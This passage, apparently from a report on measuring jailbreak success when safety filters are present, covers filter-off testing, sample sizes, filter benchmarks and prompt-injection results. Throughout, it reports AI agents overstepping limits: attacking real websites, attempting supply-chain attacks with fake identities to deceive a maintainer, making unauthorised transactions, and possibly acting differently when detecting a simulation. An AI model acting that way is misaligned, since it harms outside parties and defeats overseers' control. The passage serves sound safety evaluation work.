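When all four categories are turned off, the fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information keep running, and a separate citation filter can still stop an answer that may repeat existing text.

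A harmless question can run into these limits. FRAMES is a Google benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia articles. In *Refusal from Gemini with content from this benchmark?*, a post on the benchmark's discussion page, the user codelion described a prompt containing the Wikipedia text about Dwight Schrute, a character in the sitcom *The Office*. Every Gemini model blocked it, even with all the safety settings at "None".

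This is one user's report, and nobody from Google replied to it on the page. The post doesn't give a block code, so it's unclear which filter acted. A prompt full of Wikipedia text might have triggered the citation filter, but that is a guess. An evaluator who assumed that "None" meant no filters would have blamed the model for refusing a question about a sitcom.

The evaluator therefore needs to check a filter-off run for block codes too. If 10 of 400 probes are still blocked, the lower and upper bounds on the model's ASR are 2.5 percentage points apart. That gap is much narrower than the 85 points for system A with its filter on, but the evaluator should still report it.

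### When the developer turns the classifiers off

Developers can test their own models without filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company runs its jailbreak evaluations on the main model without its production safeguards, so the section on these evaluations "only measures one layer of robustness". OpenAI's earlier post left open whether classifiers contributed to Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks. If that figure comes from the same evaluations, classifiers did not contribute to it.

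The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% still favours Astra, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The company says it expects those models to score lower. However, it took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

Outside evaluators need the developer's agreement to test a model with its filters removed. AISI has such agreements with several companies, and its *Incident Report* describes what happened in tests it ran under them in July 2026. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had live internet access so they could download tools.

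These runs measured capability rather than alignment. AISI told the agents to break into the simulated network and retrieve a piece of hidden data, so they were not misbehaving when they did. The classifiers were off because a blocked response would have looked like a lack of skill. Nobody can calculate a jailbreak success rate from the results, but the same kind of access would allow a jailbreak test.

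The runs accidentally produced evidence about alignment. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

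By these counts, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 with Sol. The difference is weak evidence about the two models' general behaviour, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond its instructions.

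### Filter-off tests need their own containment

A filter that spoils a measurement may also prevent the test from causing harm. AISI discovered the July activity only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of that alert, three days after the activity had begun. It has since said that it will require evaluators to justify internet access and will monitor tests while they run.

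Testers need to check that the model is isolated, not just promise that it is. OpenAI (2026), in a post on third-party testing, described a separate incident at Irregular, a security company testing OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The name made up for a target happened to match a real web domain, and a model broke into the real site.

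AISI ran a later test without internet access and with the developer's safeguards disabled again. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). This time a router error inside the simulation let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Because there was no internet connection, the error didn't expose anyone outside.

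A jailbreak benchmark that only collects text needs less protection than a test of agents with tools. The main danger is the answers, since a successful run with the filters off produces a file of harmful instructions that the evaluator has to store securely.

### The September 2026 simulation of GPT-6 Astra

After the July incident, AISI tested whether models would repeat that behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target depends on. Other AI models generated a fake result for every command, so there was nothing real to attack, and a model could "contact" a software maintainer without any message leaving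 the test.

The researchers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model itself would do. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 500 runs. Astra reached the last stage, delivering a malicious payload, in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never reached it, but the researchers tested that model on fewer scenarios.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 29.2% as the rate of completed attacks, but the technical report counts attempts to deliver the payload, including some that the simulated maintainer blocked.

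The most quoted follow-up result comes from only 10 of the 100 scenarios, the ones in which Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions against outside targets in early testing. Astra took such actions in 26 of 50 runs (52%) with the original instructions, and in 4 of 49 (8%) after the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The drop is good evidence that clearer instructions help, but neither rate describes the full set of scenarios.

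Souly and colleagues think Astra may have behaved worse in some runs because it had detected that the environment was simulated. On the other hand, some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. They also say that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, so the 29% can't be used as an estimate for the product.

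OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) seems to contradict these results, because it describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both claims rest partly on tests without cyber safeguards. In one test, OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets around very difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI found the opposite ranking in its supply-chain scenarios.

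Both findings can be correct. OpenAI tested two planted targets and warns that a zero result on them is little evidence about other tasks, while AISI used scenarios written to elicit one particular kind of attack. Removing the filter ensures that the results come from the model, but they still depend heavily on the situations tested.

### Finishing the 400-probe example

Suppose the developer of system A agrees to a run with the filter off, and the evaluator sends the model all 400 probes. The model gives 60 harmful answers, so its model ASR is 15%. Comparing each probe's result with its result in the original run shows what the filter contributed.

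| Filter's decision in the original run | Harmful answers with the filter off | Refusals with the filter off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Blocked | 48 | 292 | 340 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The filter prevents 48 harmful answers, cutting the number that users would receive from 60 to 12. Its other 292 blocks, about 86% of the total, make no difference to the outcome on this test set because the model would have refused those requests anyway. Those blocks may still be useful, since a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt.

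The filter-off run also shows that system B's model, at 10%, is better aligned on these probes than system A's, at 15%. System A is still the safer product because its filter more than makes up for its weaker model.

The 5-point difference between the models could be larger or smaller on other probes of the same kind. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 9.6 points, which favours B but only just excludes a tie. Both models received the same probes, so an evaluator with the full records could compare them more precisely, probe by probe.

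### Do the filter and the model miss the same probes?

The filter passes 15% of the probes, and the model alone gives harmful answers to 15%. If these two kinds of failure were unrelated, the share of probes that got past both would be

0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, or 2.25%

If the filter and the model failed independently, both would fail on 9 of the 400 probes, but the actual number is 12, or 3%. The model gives harmful answers to 20% of the probes that the filter passes, compared with 14% of those it blocks. In the equation from Alotaibi and Ahmed, this is a correlation of about +0.06.

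Because of the overlap, multiplying two separately published figures, the filter's pass rate and the model's filter-off ASR, would give 2.25% and understate the system ASR by a quarter. The overlap also explains why the 20% ASR among probes that reached the model overestimated the filter-off ASR for the whole test set, which was 15%.

However, three extra harmful answers could easily be chance. If the filter had let through 60 probes at random, they would have included 12 or more of the 60 dangerous ones about one time in six. The 95% interval for the difference between 20% and 14% runs from about −5 to +17 points, so the data are compatible with no overlap beyond chance, or with a filter that does slightly better on the probes where the model is weak.

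With 4,000 probes and the same proportions, 120 harmful answers would get through instead of the 90 expected if the failures were unrelated, and chance would be a poor explanation. A single average can still hide a serious overlap. If most of the 12 harmful answers came from one type of disguise, both layers would be weak against it, and the evaluator would see this only by breaking the table down by attack.

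### Is the filter-off model the one that people use?

A developer can object that a filter-off test examined a different model from the one it sells. OpenAI made roughly this objection to AISI's December results. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

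The missing safeguards mentioned in this reply don't count against a filter-off test, because the evaluator removed them on purpose and makes no claim about the product. But the difference in version could matter a great deal. If OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, the released model might refuse requests that the tested one accepted.

The system prompt can matter just as much. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when to ask the user before acting. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Removing the instructions along with the filters would therefore have more than doubled Sol's measured rate and exaggerated the gap between the two models in normal use.

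Small details of the test software can also affect how the model behaves. In AISI's supply-chain simulation, Astra often asked whether it was allowed to attack an outside target. A human user might have said no, but Inspect's standard agent replied with a stock message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this message as permission.

The account used for testing can also affect the results, because Astra's refusals vary with the user's risk rating. A trusted evaluator might get answers that a suspected attacker would not.

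The evaluator can therefore first compare the two configurations by asking the developer to confirm the exact model version, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools and account permissions for both runs, and which classifiers were off. If the provider offers a setting that records the filter's scores without blocking, using it on the deployed system avoids most differences between the runs, because nothing else has to change.

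The original run provides a second check, because the 60 probes that the filter passed reached the model both times. The model should therefore give harmful answers to them at about the same rate with the filter on or off. In the example, it gave 12 such answers in each run. If it had given 30 with the filter off, something other than the filter would almost certainly have changed.

Sixty probes will reveal only a large change, though, because two runs of the same model could differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. Sending each probe 10 times in both configurations would reduce that to about 4.5 points. Harmless prompts also help. The filter should pass them in both runs, so a change in how often the model refuses them may indicate a different system prompt or model version.

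Neither comparison directly covers the 340 blocked probes. The two versions could behave identically on the mild requests the filter passes but differ on the extreme ones, perhaps because the developer's last round of training focused on those. If the developer can't confirm that the model is the same, the 15% applies only to the version the evaluator tested, and the worst-case limits of 3% to 88% still apply to the deployed model.

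## How should test prompts be chosen when the filters cannot be removed?

Most outside evaluators can't arrange a test with the filters off, but they can choose which prompts to send. A well-chosen set can raise the share of prompts that reach the model and make clear which kinds of request the results cover. It can't show how the model would answer the prompts that the filters still block.

An evaluator who sends only requests likely to pass the filter tests the model on harmful requests that the filter misses. This is useful, since the model has to handle those requests without the filter's help. But the result doesn't apply to harmful requests in general, because filters don't block at random.

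### Scoring candidates with a stand-in filter

An evaluator who can't run the provider's filter in advance can download an open one and score every candidate prompt with that instead. The evaluator then groups the prompts by score and draws a random sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling. The evaluator scores each prompt once and doesn't reword it, since rewriting prompts until they score lower could change what they ask for.

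Suppose the evaluator had grouped system A's 400 probes this way. The split below is invented, but as before, 60 probes in total reached the model and 12 drew harmful answers.

| Stand-in's score | Probes sent | Reached the model | Harmful answers | Limits on model ASR | Probes to send for 100 to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 24 (60%) | 6 | 15% to 55% | 167 |
| Middle | 120 | 24 (20%) | 4 | 3% to 83% | 500 |
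| High | 240 | 12 (5%) | 2 | 1% to 96% | 2,000 |

The grouping shows that the run provides almost no evidence about how the model responds to the requests that look most harmful. Testing the model properly on those requests would take 2,000 probes. Sending only low-scoring requests would take far fewer, but the result would cover only a tenth of the original test set. If the evaluator samples some groups more heavily than others, an overall figure has to weight each group by its share of the original set.

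All this depends on the stand-in's scores predicting what the real filter does. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters, some of them general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. On the same 1,100 plainly worded harmful requests, the share caught ranged from 18% for ShieldGemma-2B to 95% for a version of Qwen3Guard. Filters also differ in the kinds of request they miss. OpenAI's moderation service caught 90% of the cybersecurity requests and 68% of the sexual ones. A Microsoft text-analysis service caught 7% and 93% respectively, though its figures come from a single run. An evaluator who used the Microsoft service as a stand-in for OpenAI's would expect nearly all the cybersecurity probes to reach the model, when OpenAI's service would probably block most of them.

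A stand-in filter's results may also depend on the source of the test prompts. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97% as a filter, but another Mistral model had written some of the harmful requests. After the researchers paraphrased those requests, the filter's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed materially. They concluded that the filter had been recognising the style of a related model.

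Using a commercial model as the stand-in brings back the original problem, because its provider may filter the requests too. When Waibl and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 100 requests involving harm to minors, Google blocked about 42 of them in each run. The researchers counted those blocks as "harmful" verdicts.

### Pairing harmful and harmless requests

A matched pair is a harmful request and a harmless one that are otherwise as alike as possible. Xin and colleagues matched requests by topic. Waibl and colleagues matched them by jailbreak style instead, putting 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests through the same set of styles. They still labelled the harmless requests as harmless after this step, because they wanted to know whether filters detect harmful intent or just unusual form.

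| Filter's decisions on a pair | What it suggests about the filter | What the evaluator learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks only the harmful request | It reacts to the harm | Only how it answers the harmless request |
| Blocks both | It reacts to the topic or the disguise | Nothing |
| Passes both | It misses the harm | Whether it treats the two requests differently |
| Blocks only the harmless request | It makes errors, or the pair is badly matched | How it answers the harmful request, with no comparison |

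Pairs are most useful for judging alignment when both prompts pass the filter. Suppose 60 pairs do, and the model refuses 48 of the harmful requests. If it also refuses 45 of the harmless ones, its low ASR mostly reflects refusal of the topic as a whole, whereas refusing only 3 would show that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How many probes to send

The usual formula for the number of observations needed to estimate a proportion is

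n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected proportion, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2

which rounds up to 385. These have to be probes that reach the model. At system A's reach rate of 15%, the evaluator has to send 385/0.15, or about 2,567.

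| Reach rate | Probes to send for 385 to reach the model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 770 |
| 15% | 2,567 |
| 5% | 7,700 |

Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would require 1,537 probes to reach the model, which means sending about 10,250 if 15% still get through. At the original 5-point margin, an evaluator who is confident that the ASR among probes that reach the model is near 20% needs only 246 of them, which means sending 1,640.

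A pilot run can estimate the reach rate before the full test, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 15 of 100 pilot probes reach the model, the 95% Wilson interval for the reach rate is about 9% to 23%, and the full run could need from 1,650 to 4,140 probes. Using system A's 400 probes as the pilot narrows that range to about 2,050 to 3,250. Even if the reach rate is exactly 15%, fewer than 385 probes would reach the model in nearly half of all runs of 2,567. Sending about 2,800 would make a shortfall unlikely.

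The pilot has to be a random sample of the same candidates, sent under the same account and settings as the full run, with control probes included. Keeping only the probes that passed the filter in the pilot is also risky. Some will have passed by luck, especially those close to the filter's threshold, so fewer will pass in the full run.

The formula assumes that the probes are independent, and they often aren't, because researchers tend to produce many versions of a few base requests. If each base request has m versions that reach the model, and r is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same request, the variance grows by a factor of

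1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose the 385 reached probes are five versions each of 77 requests, and r is 0.3. The factor is then 2.2, so the 385 probes carry about as much information as 175 independent ones, and the margin of error is 7.4 points instead of 5. Waibl and colleagues widened some of their intervals for this reason. One of their test sets contained hundreds of versions of a single harmless sentence, so the false-alarm rate on that set reflects the range of disguises much better than the range of harmless requests.

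However many probes the evaluator sends, the worst-case limits on model ASR stay as wide as before.

### Some filters react to wording more than to harm

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that several specialised filters caught plainly worded harmful requests less often than harmful requests in jailbreak styles. Its benchmark, BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 prompts in jailbreak styles.

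| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreak-style harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% |

The headings of these two columns appear to be swapped in the paper's main results table. The order here follows the paper's separate table of plain requests by category, whose averages match the plain-request figures above. In that table, LLM Guard caught no plain requests in nine of the eleven categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction.

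The researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that some of the filters flagged anything written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The benchmark's overall score didn't penalize this because it counts false alarms only on plainly worded harmless prompts, and LLM Guard raised none on those prompts.

The comparison is a little unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are built to detect jailbreaks, not harmful topics. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in a real product has to deal with both. They tested the filters in early 2025, but dedicated jailbreak detectors still reacted strongly to a prompt's form in the later BELLS-O results. The median detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak styles, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models used as filters. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but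 also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

Filters trained to recognise harmful content can show the reverse pattern. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the detection rates of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter fell by 24% to 37% when harmful prompts used jailbreak styles. They were promoting their own filter, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones, but Xin and colleagues' results for disguised prompts are consistent with theirs.

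The kind of filter therefore affects which requests reach the model. Suppose a test set has 200 plain and 200 disguised requests, and the model gives harmful answers to 5% of the plain ones and 40% of the disguised ones. A jailbreak detector passes every plain request and blocks 80% of the disguised ones. A content filter blocks 80% of the plain requests and 60% of the disguised ones.

| | Behind the jailbreak detector | Behind the content filter | No filter |
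|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that reach the model | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Disguised requests that reach the model | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmful answers | 26 | 34 | 90 |
| ASR among reached probes | 11% | 28% | 22.5% |

The same model looks more than twice as unsafe behind the content filter than behind the other filter. In this example, the evaluator can remove the difference by reporting plain and disguised requests separately, which gives 5% and 40% behind either filter. With real data, this works only if the filter's decisions within each kind of request are unrelated to how the model would respond.

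Reporting them separately also helps because the two kinds of failure may have different causes. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) distinguishes answering a request despite recognising that it is harmful from failing to recognise the harm because of how the request is encoded. Mariaccia and colleagues looked for the first kind of failure by asking models, in a separate query, whether a prompt was harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classification conflicted with its behaviour on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures also include prompts that a model called harmless but refused. This check is weaker still on a filtered product, where the filter may also block the question about the prompt.

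### When a softened request no longer deserves refusal

The most serious risk of choosing prompts that pass the filter is that they may no longer be harmful. Suppose an evaluator starts with a request for a working phishing email and keeps editing it until it passes. It may end up as a question about why people fall for phishing, which a company trainer might ask and a well-aligned model should answer. If the evaluator still labels it "phishing", a helpful answer counts as a jailbreak.

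The error can be large. Suppose 100 edited requests reach the model, which answers 40. Reviewers then find that 30 of the 100 no longer ask for anything harmful, and that the model answered all 30. The model therefore failed on 10 of the 70 harmful requests, a failure rate of 14% rather than 40%.

A filter score is a poor safeguard against this, because filters respond to phrasing as well as meaning. *D-Judge* (2026) describes how to build pairs of answers that pass an automatic test for equivalent meaning but get different harmfulness scores from Llama Guard. The pairs are answers, not requests, but there is little reason to expect filters to treat requests differently. A request's score could therefore fall because it sounds milder, even if it is just as harmful.

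Reviewers can better judge whether a revised request is still harmful if they don't know the filter's score or the model's response. They can ask whether a complete and accurate answer to it would still give the help that made the original harmful. If so, the revision still deserves refusal, however polite it sounds. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a jailbreak defence, includes a written check on whether a reconstructed request "hides or softens" a harmful objective in the original. An evaluator could adapt this check, but would have to treat hiding and softening separately, since a hidden objective is still harmful and a softened one may not be. If the prompts come in matched pairs and reviewers often can't tell which request is meant to be harmful, the harmful requests have probably become too mild.

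The judge needs similar instructions. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tells its judge to score the answer itself and ignore whether the request was labeled harmful or harmless. Its instructions also say that attack-related vocabulary and ordinary defensive code don't count as harmful by themselves.

Both BELLS benchmarks tried to settle the labels before testing any filter. For BELLS, GPT-4 sorted the prompts, and two AI safety experts then had to agree on every borderline or harmful one. BELLS-O leaves out borderline requests, and two of its authors approved every request. Both procedures can still produce wrong labels. In the "expert advice" category of BELLS, GPT-4 flagged only 30% of the requests labeled harmful, and DeepSeek V3 only 3%. The models may be too lenient on such requests, or the labels may be debatable.

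Good filters catch nearly all unambiguous requests. Behind a filter as effective as Qwen3Guard, only about 56 of the 1,100 harmful requests in BELLS-O would reach the model. Getting 385 through would take about 7,500 requests of the same quality, each checked by a person. An evaluator can therefore get either clear labels or a high reach rate with modest effort, but not both.

A prompt set tuned to one filter can also become outdated when the filter changes. If an evaluator picks 500 requests because the current filter passes them, and an update then blocks 400, the remaining 100 are no longer the sample the evaluator designed. The new filter alone could lower system ASR, even if the provider hadn't changed the model. Waibl and colleagues left out prompts optimised against a particular model for a related reason, and they advise people choosing a filter to repeat the evaluation as filters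 change. For a jailbreak test, it makes sense to keep a fixed random set alongside the tuned one and run a new pilot after each update. Because nobody chose the fixed set for getting past the filter, a change in its reach rate shows how the filter has changed.

### The Four-Checkpoint Framework

Another approach is to design probes that each target one layer and infer from the results which layer is weak. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, do this with their Four-Checkpoint Framework. They divide a system's defences by stage (input or output) and by what they detect (literal wording or underlying intent), which gives four checkpoints. They assign each of 13 jailbreak techniques to one checkpoint.

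The test set began with 81 harmful requests selected from 1,879 prompts in four existing benchmarks. Applying the techniques to these requests, and keeping each plain request for comparison, produced 1,104 tests per model, or 3,312 across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the answers, grading each from 0 to 3. The weighted attack success rate is the average grade divided by 3.

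| Grade | Share of answers | Weight | Contribution to the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, full refusal | 28.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1, partial leak | 7.0% | 1/3 | 2.3 points |
| 2, majority leak | 41.7% | 2/3 | 27.8 points |
| 3, full compliance | 22.6% | 1 | 22.6 points |

The binary ASR, which counts only full compliance, is 22.6%. The weighted rate is 52.7%, and more than half of it comes from majority leaks. The paper argues, with some justification, that a binary score hides answers that begin with a refusal but then give most of the harmful information. But the weights are a convention. They count three partial leaks as equal to one fully harmful answer, though the actual danger may differ.

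The weighted rates by checkpoint look like a diagnosis of where each system is weak.

| Probe's intended target | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Input, wording | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Input, intent | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Output, wording | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output, intent | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that input defences against altered wording are strong and that output defences are the weakest. However, they infer which layer acted from the technique and never observe it directly. The metadata they describe recording includes the time, model version and parameters, but not block codes or stop reasons.

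In one of their own examples, a probe aimed at the input-wording checkpoint split a request into pieces. Claude commented on the splitting and then refused, so a model had clearly read the prompt. The refusal is good evidence that the model recognised the trick, but it isn't evidence of a strong keyword filter in front of the model.

The output results are hard to interpret for a different reason. The paper acknowledges that its output-stage probes also carry the kind of framing used against input-intent checks, and that the high success rates reflect both together. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a request has to get past the input defences before it can test the output defences. But the study includes no runs with the output-stage element alone, and it gives no evidence that an output filter was running at all, so the results could reflect either a weak filter or a missing one.

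Drift from the original requests may also have inflated these rates. Some of the output-stage probes ask how to detect or investigate a crime instead of how to commit one. The paper argues that a detailed answer can contain the same dangerous information, and in some cases it surely does. But the judge received only the category of harm, not the original request, so it couldn't check whether the question had changed. In one published example, it graded an answer about recognising misinformation campaigns as full compliance because someone could reverse-engineer the advice. A judge following the rules in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* might well have disagreed.

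The paper describes the checkpoints as a "useful abstraction", not a claim about how the products are built. It also cites earlier research in which response times suggested that commercial chatbots filter both inputs and outputs. Its judge agreed with manual grading on 91 of 100 answers. In a test that repeated 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model ten times each, the grades stayed within one level of each other in 91.9% of cases. That is reasonably stable, although a shift between grades 2 and 3 changes the binary ASR.

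The data still show that all three systems refused most of the plain requests, and that their responses to the same requests varied widely depending on how the researchers presented them. The harmful answers are also evidence about the models themselves. Only the refusals are ambiguous, because either the model or a filter could have produced them.

This lets us use the published rates to put limits on each model's ASR, counting only full compliance as harmful. The upper limits assume that a filter could have produced any of the full refusals. They also assume that no filter shortened the other answers, no substitute model wrote them, and the judge graded correctly.

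| System | Full compliance | Full refusal | Limits on model ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 37.5% | 15.0% to 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 25.8% | 26.2% | 25.8% to 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.9% | 22.6% | 26.9% to 49.5% |

The limits are much narrower than system A's because at least 71% of the probes drew a substantive answer and so must have reached a model. They still overlap almost completely. Claude was the safest of the three systems on this test set, but without knowing how many of its refusals came from a filter, we can't tell whether it was also the best-aligned model.

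## When should the whole system be tested, and when the model alone?

Claude's good score in the checkpoint study could have come from its filters or its training. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care which, but the score is very little help in judging whether Anthropic's training works better than OpenAI's.

### The case for testing the whole system

An attack that a filter stops does no harm, and it makes no difference to the intended victim whether a classifier or the model's training stopped it. A score for the model alone may also describe a configuration nobody can use. For example, Anthropic published a test of Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with certain detectors switched off, although the product always runs them.

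Xin and colleagues make this argument when they object that earlier studies may have overstated the practical risk by leaving filters out. That is probably right, but their main finding counts an attack as detectable if any one of six filters catches it, and a real product runs only its own. An attack that only one of the six filters detects will still get through most products if each runs just one of them.

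Whole-system tests can also reveal interactions between layers that a test of the model alone would miss. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it inferred that the product's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos 5, because the underlying model is the same. It later checked this kind of inference by measuring Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks running. The system was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The inference was nearly right, but testing only the model could not have shown that the safeguards made the measured behaviour slightly worse.

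The main weakness of a system score is that it may no longer hold after the provider updates a filter or a customer changes a setting.

### The case for testing the model alone

The model's own refusals matter more when there are fewer filters. Some people use a model with fewer filters or none, because they run open weights or have turned down the adjustable filters. Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards for vetted life-science customers and plans to do the same for cybersecurity. It also uses Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer.

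Trained behaviour also matters for harms that a filter would struggle to recognise. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm with Fable 5.1. Through the API with no system prompt, the model responded appropriately throughout 60% of them (±14 percentage points). One fault was implying that self-harm is a valid way of coping, in replies that otherwise discouraged it and directed the user to human support. A filter looking for dangerous instructions would probably pass such a reply. With the system prompt from the claude.ai app, the rate of appropriate conversations rose to 94%, but developers who build on the API have to write their own prompt.

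Agents that act on a user's behalf raise a similar problem, because the user's request may be ordinary office work that gives an input filter nothing to block. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra when the models were not given the instructions on when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI describes alignment as "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

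People also argue for testing the model alone because filters can fail, but this is a weaker argument if failures are rare. In the invented example, system A had an ASR of 3% with its filter on and 15% with it off. If the filter is off for a share f of all probes, chosen at random, the overall rate is

3% + 12% × f

If system A's filter is off for 1% of probes, its ASR rises only from 3% to 3.12%. Its ASR stays below system B's 10% until the filter is off for about 58% of probes. But if an attacker can wait for an outage, or a customer turns the filter off permanently, the relevant figure is system A's 15% ASR without the filter, not the average.

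### One model sold with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they show what each kind of test can establish about a real product. Anthropic measured hacking skills on Mythos with all safeguards off to find out what the underlying model could do. It doesn't publish the same scores for Fable. Fable's classifiers fire consistently on those tests, and on most interfaces the older Opus 4.8 then answers, so Fable performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8.

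Anthropic had outside testers try to jailbreak Fable with its safeguards on. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which could help either attackers or defenders. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

This result is good evidence about the product, at least against that attacker, but it can't show how much of the resistance came from training. In a separate test without the extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests. The two tests used different prompts and attackers, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the filters' contribution.

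The product name doesn't always identify the configuration tested. In the chapters on harmful requests and malicious agents, Anthropic ran both "Fable" and "Mythos" without the additional production safeguards, so a Fable score from those chapters is not a result for the fully protected product. Where those chapters distinguish the names, "Mythos 5.1" means the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai with one.

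### Do developers publish results with and without safeguards?

In 2026, developers publish results both for the model alone and for the whole system, but often for different tests. OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy if no other safeguards were running. It expected the rate in production to be lower, but this was not a measured result.

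OpenAI also left out system-level safeguards when it tested Astra on difficult conversations, to check that the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar". It kept the age-specific protections in place when it tested Astra for users under 18. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received several versions of Astra, including two with safeguards. The figures in OpenAI's summary come from SecureBio's capability tests, which it ran with the production classifiers off.

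Anthropic publishes results with and without its detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the user is the victim, but the measurement problem is the same. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without the detectors and 2.05% with them.

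The 9.26% attack success rate is still not a score for the model alone, because the cybersecurity and biology classifiers were running in both tests. Opus 4.8, the substitute model, wrote 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable answered. With a stronger attacker, the overall rate without the detectors was 56.87%, but again no attack succeeded on the requests that Fable answered, of which there were 2,826.

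This doesn't show that Fable is immune, because it received only the requests that the classifiers let through, and they may have diverted the ones with the most dangerous hidden instructions.

### Four users of a score

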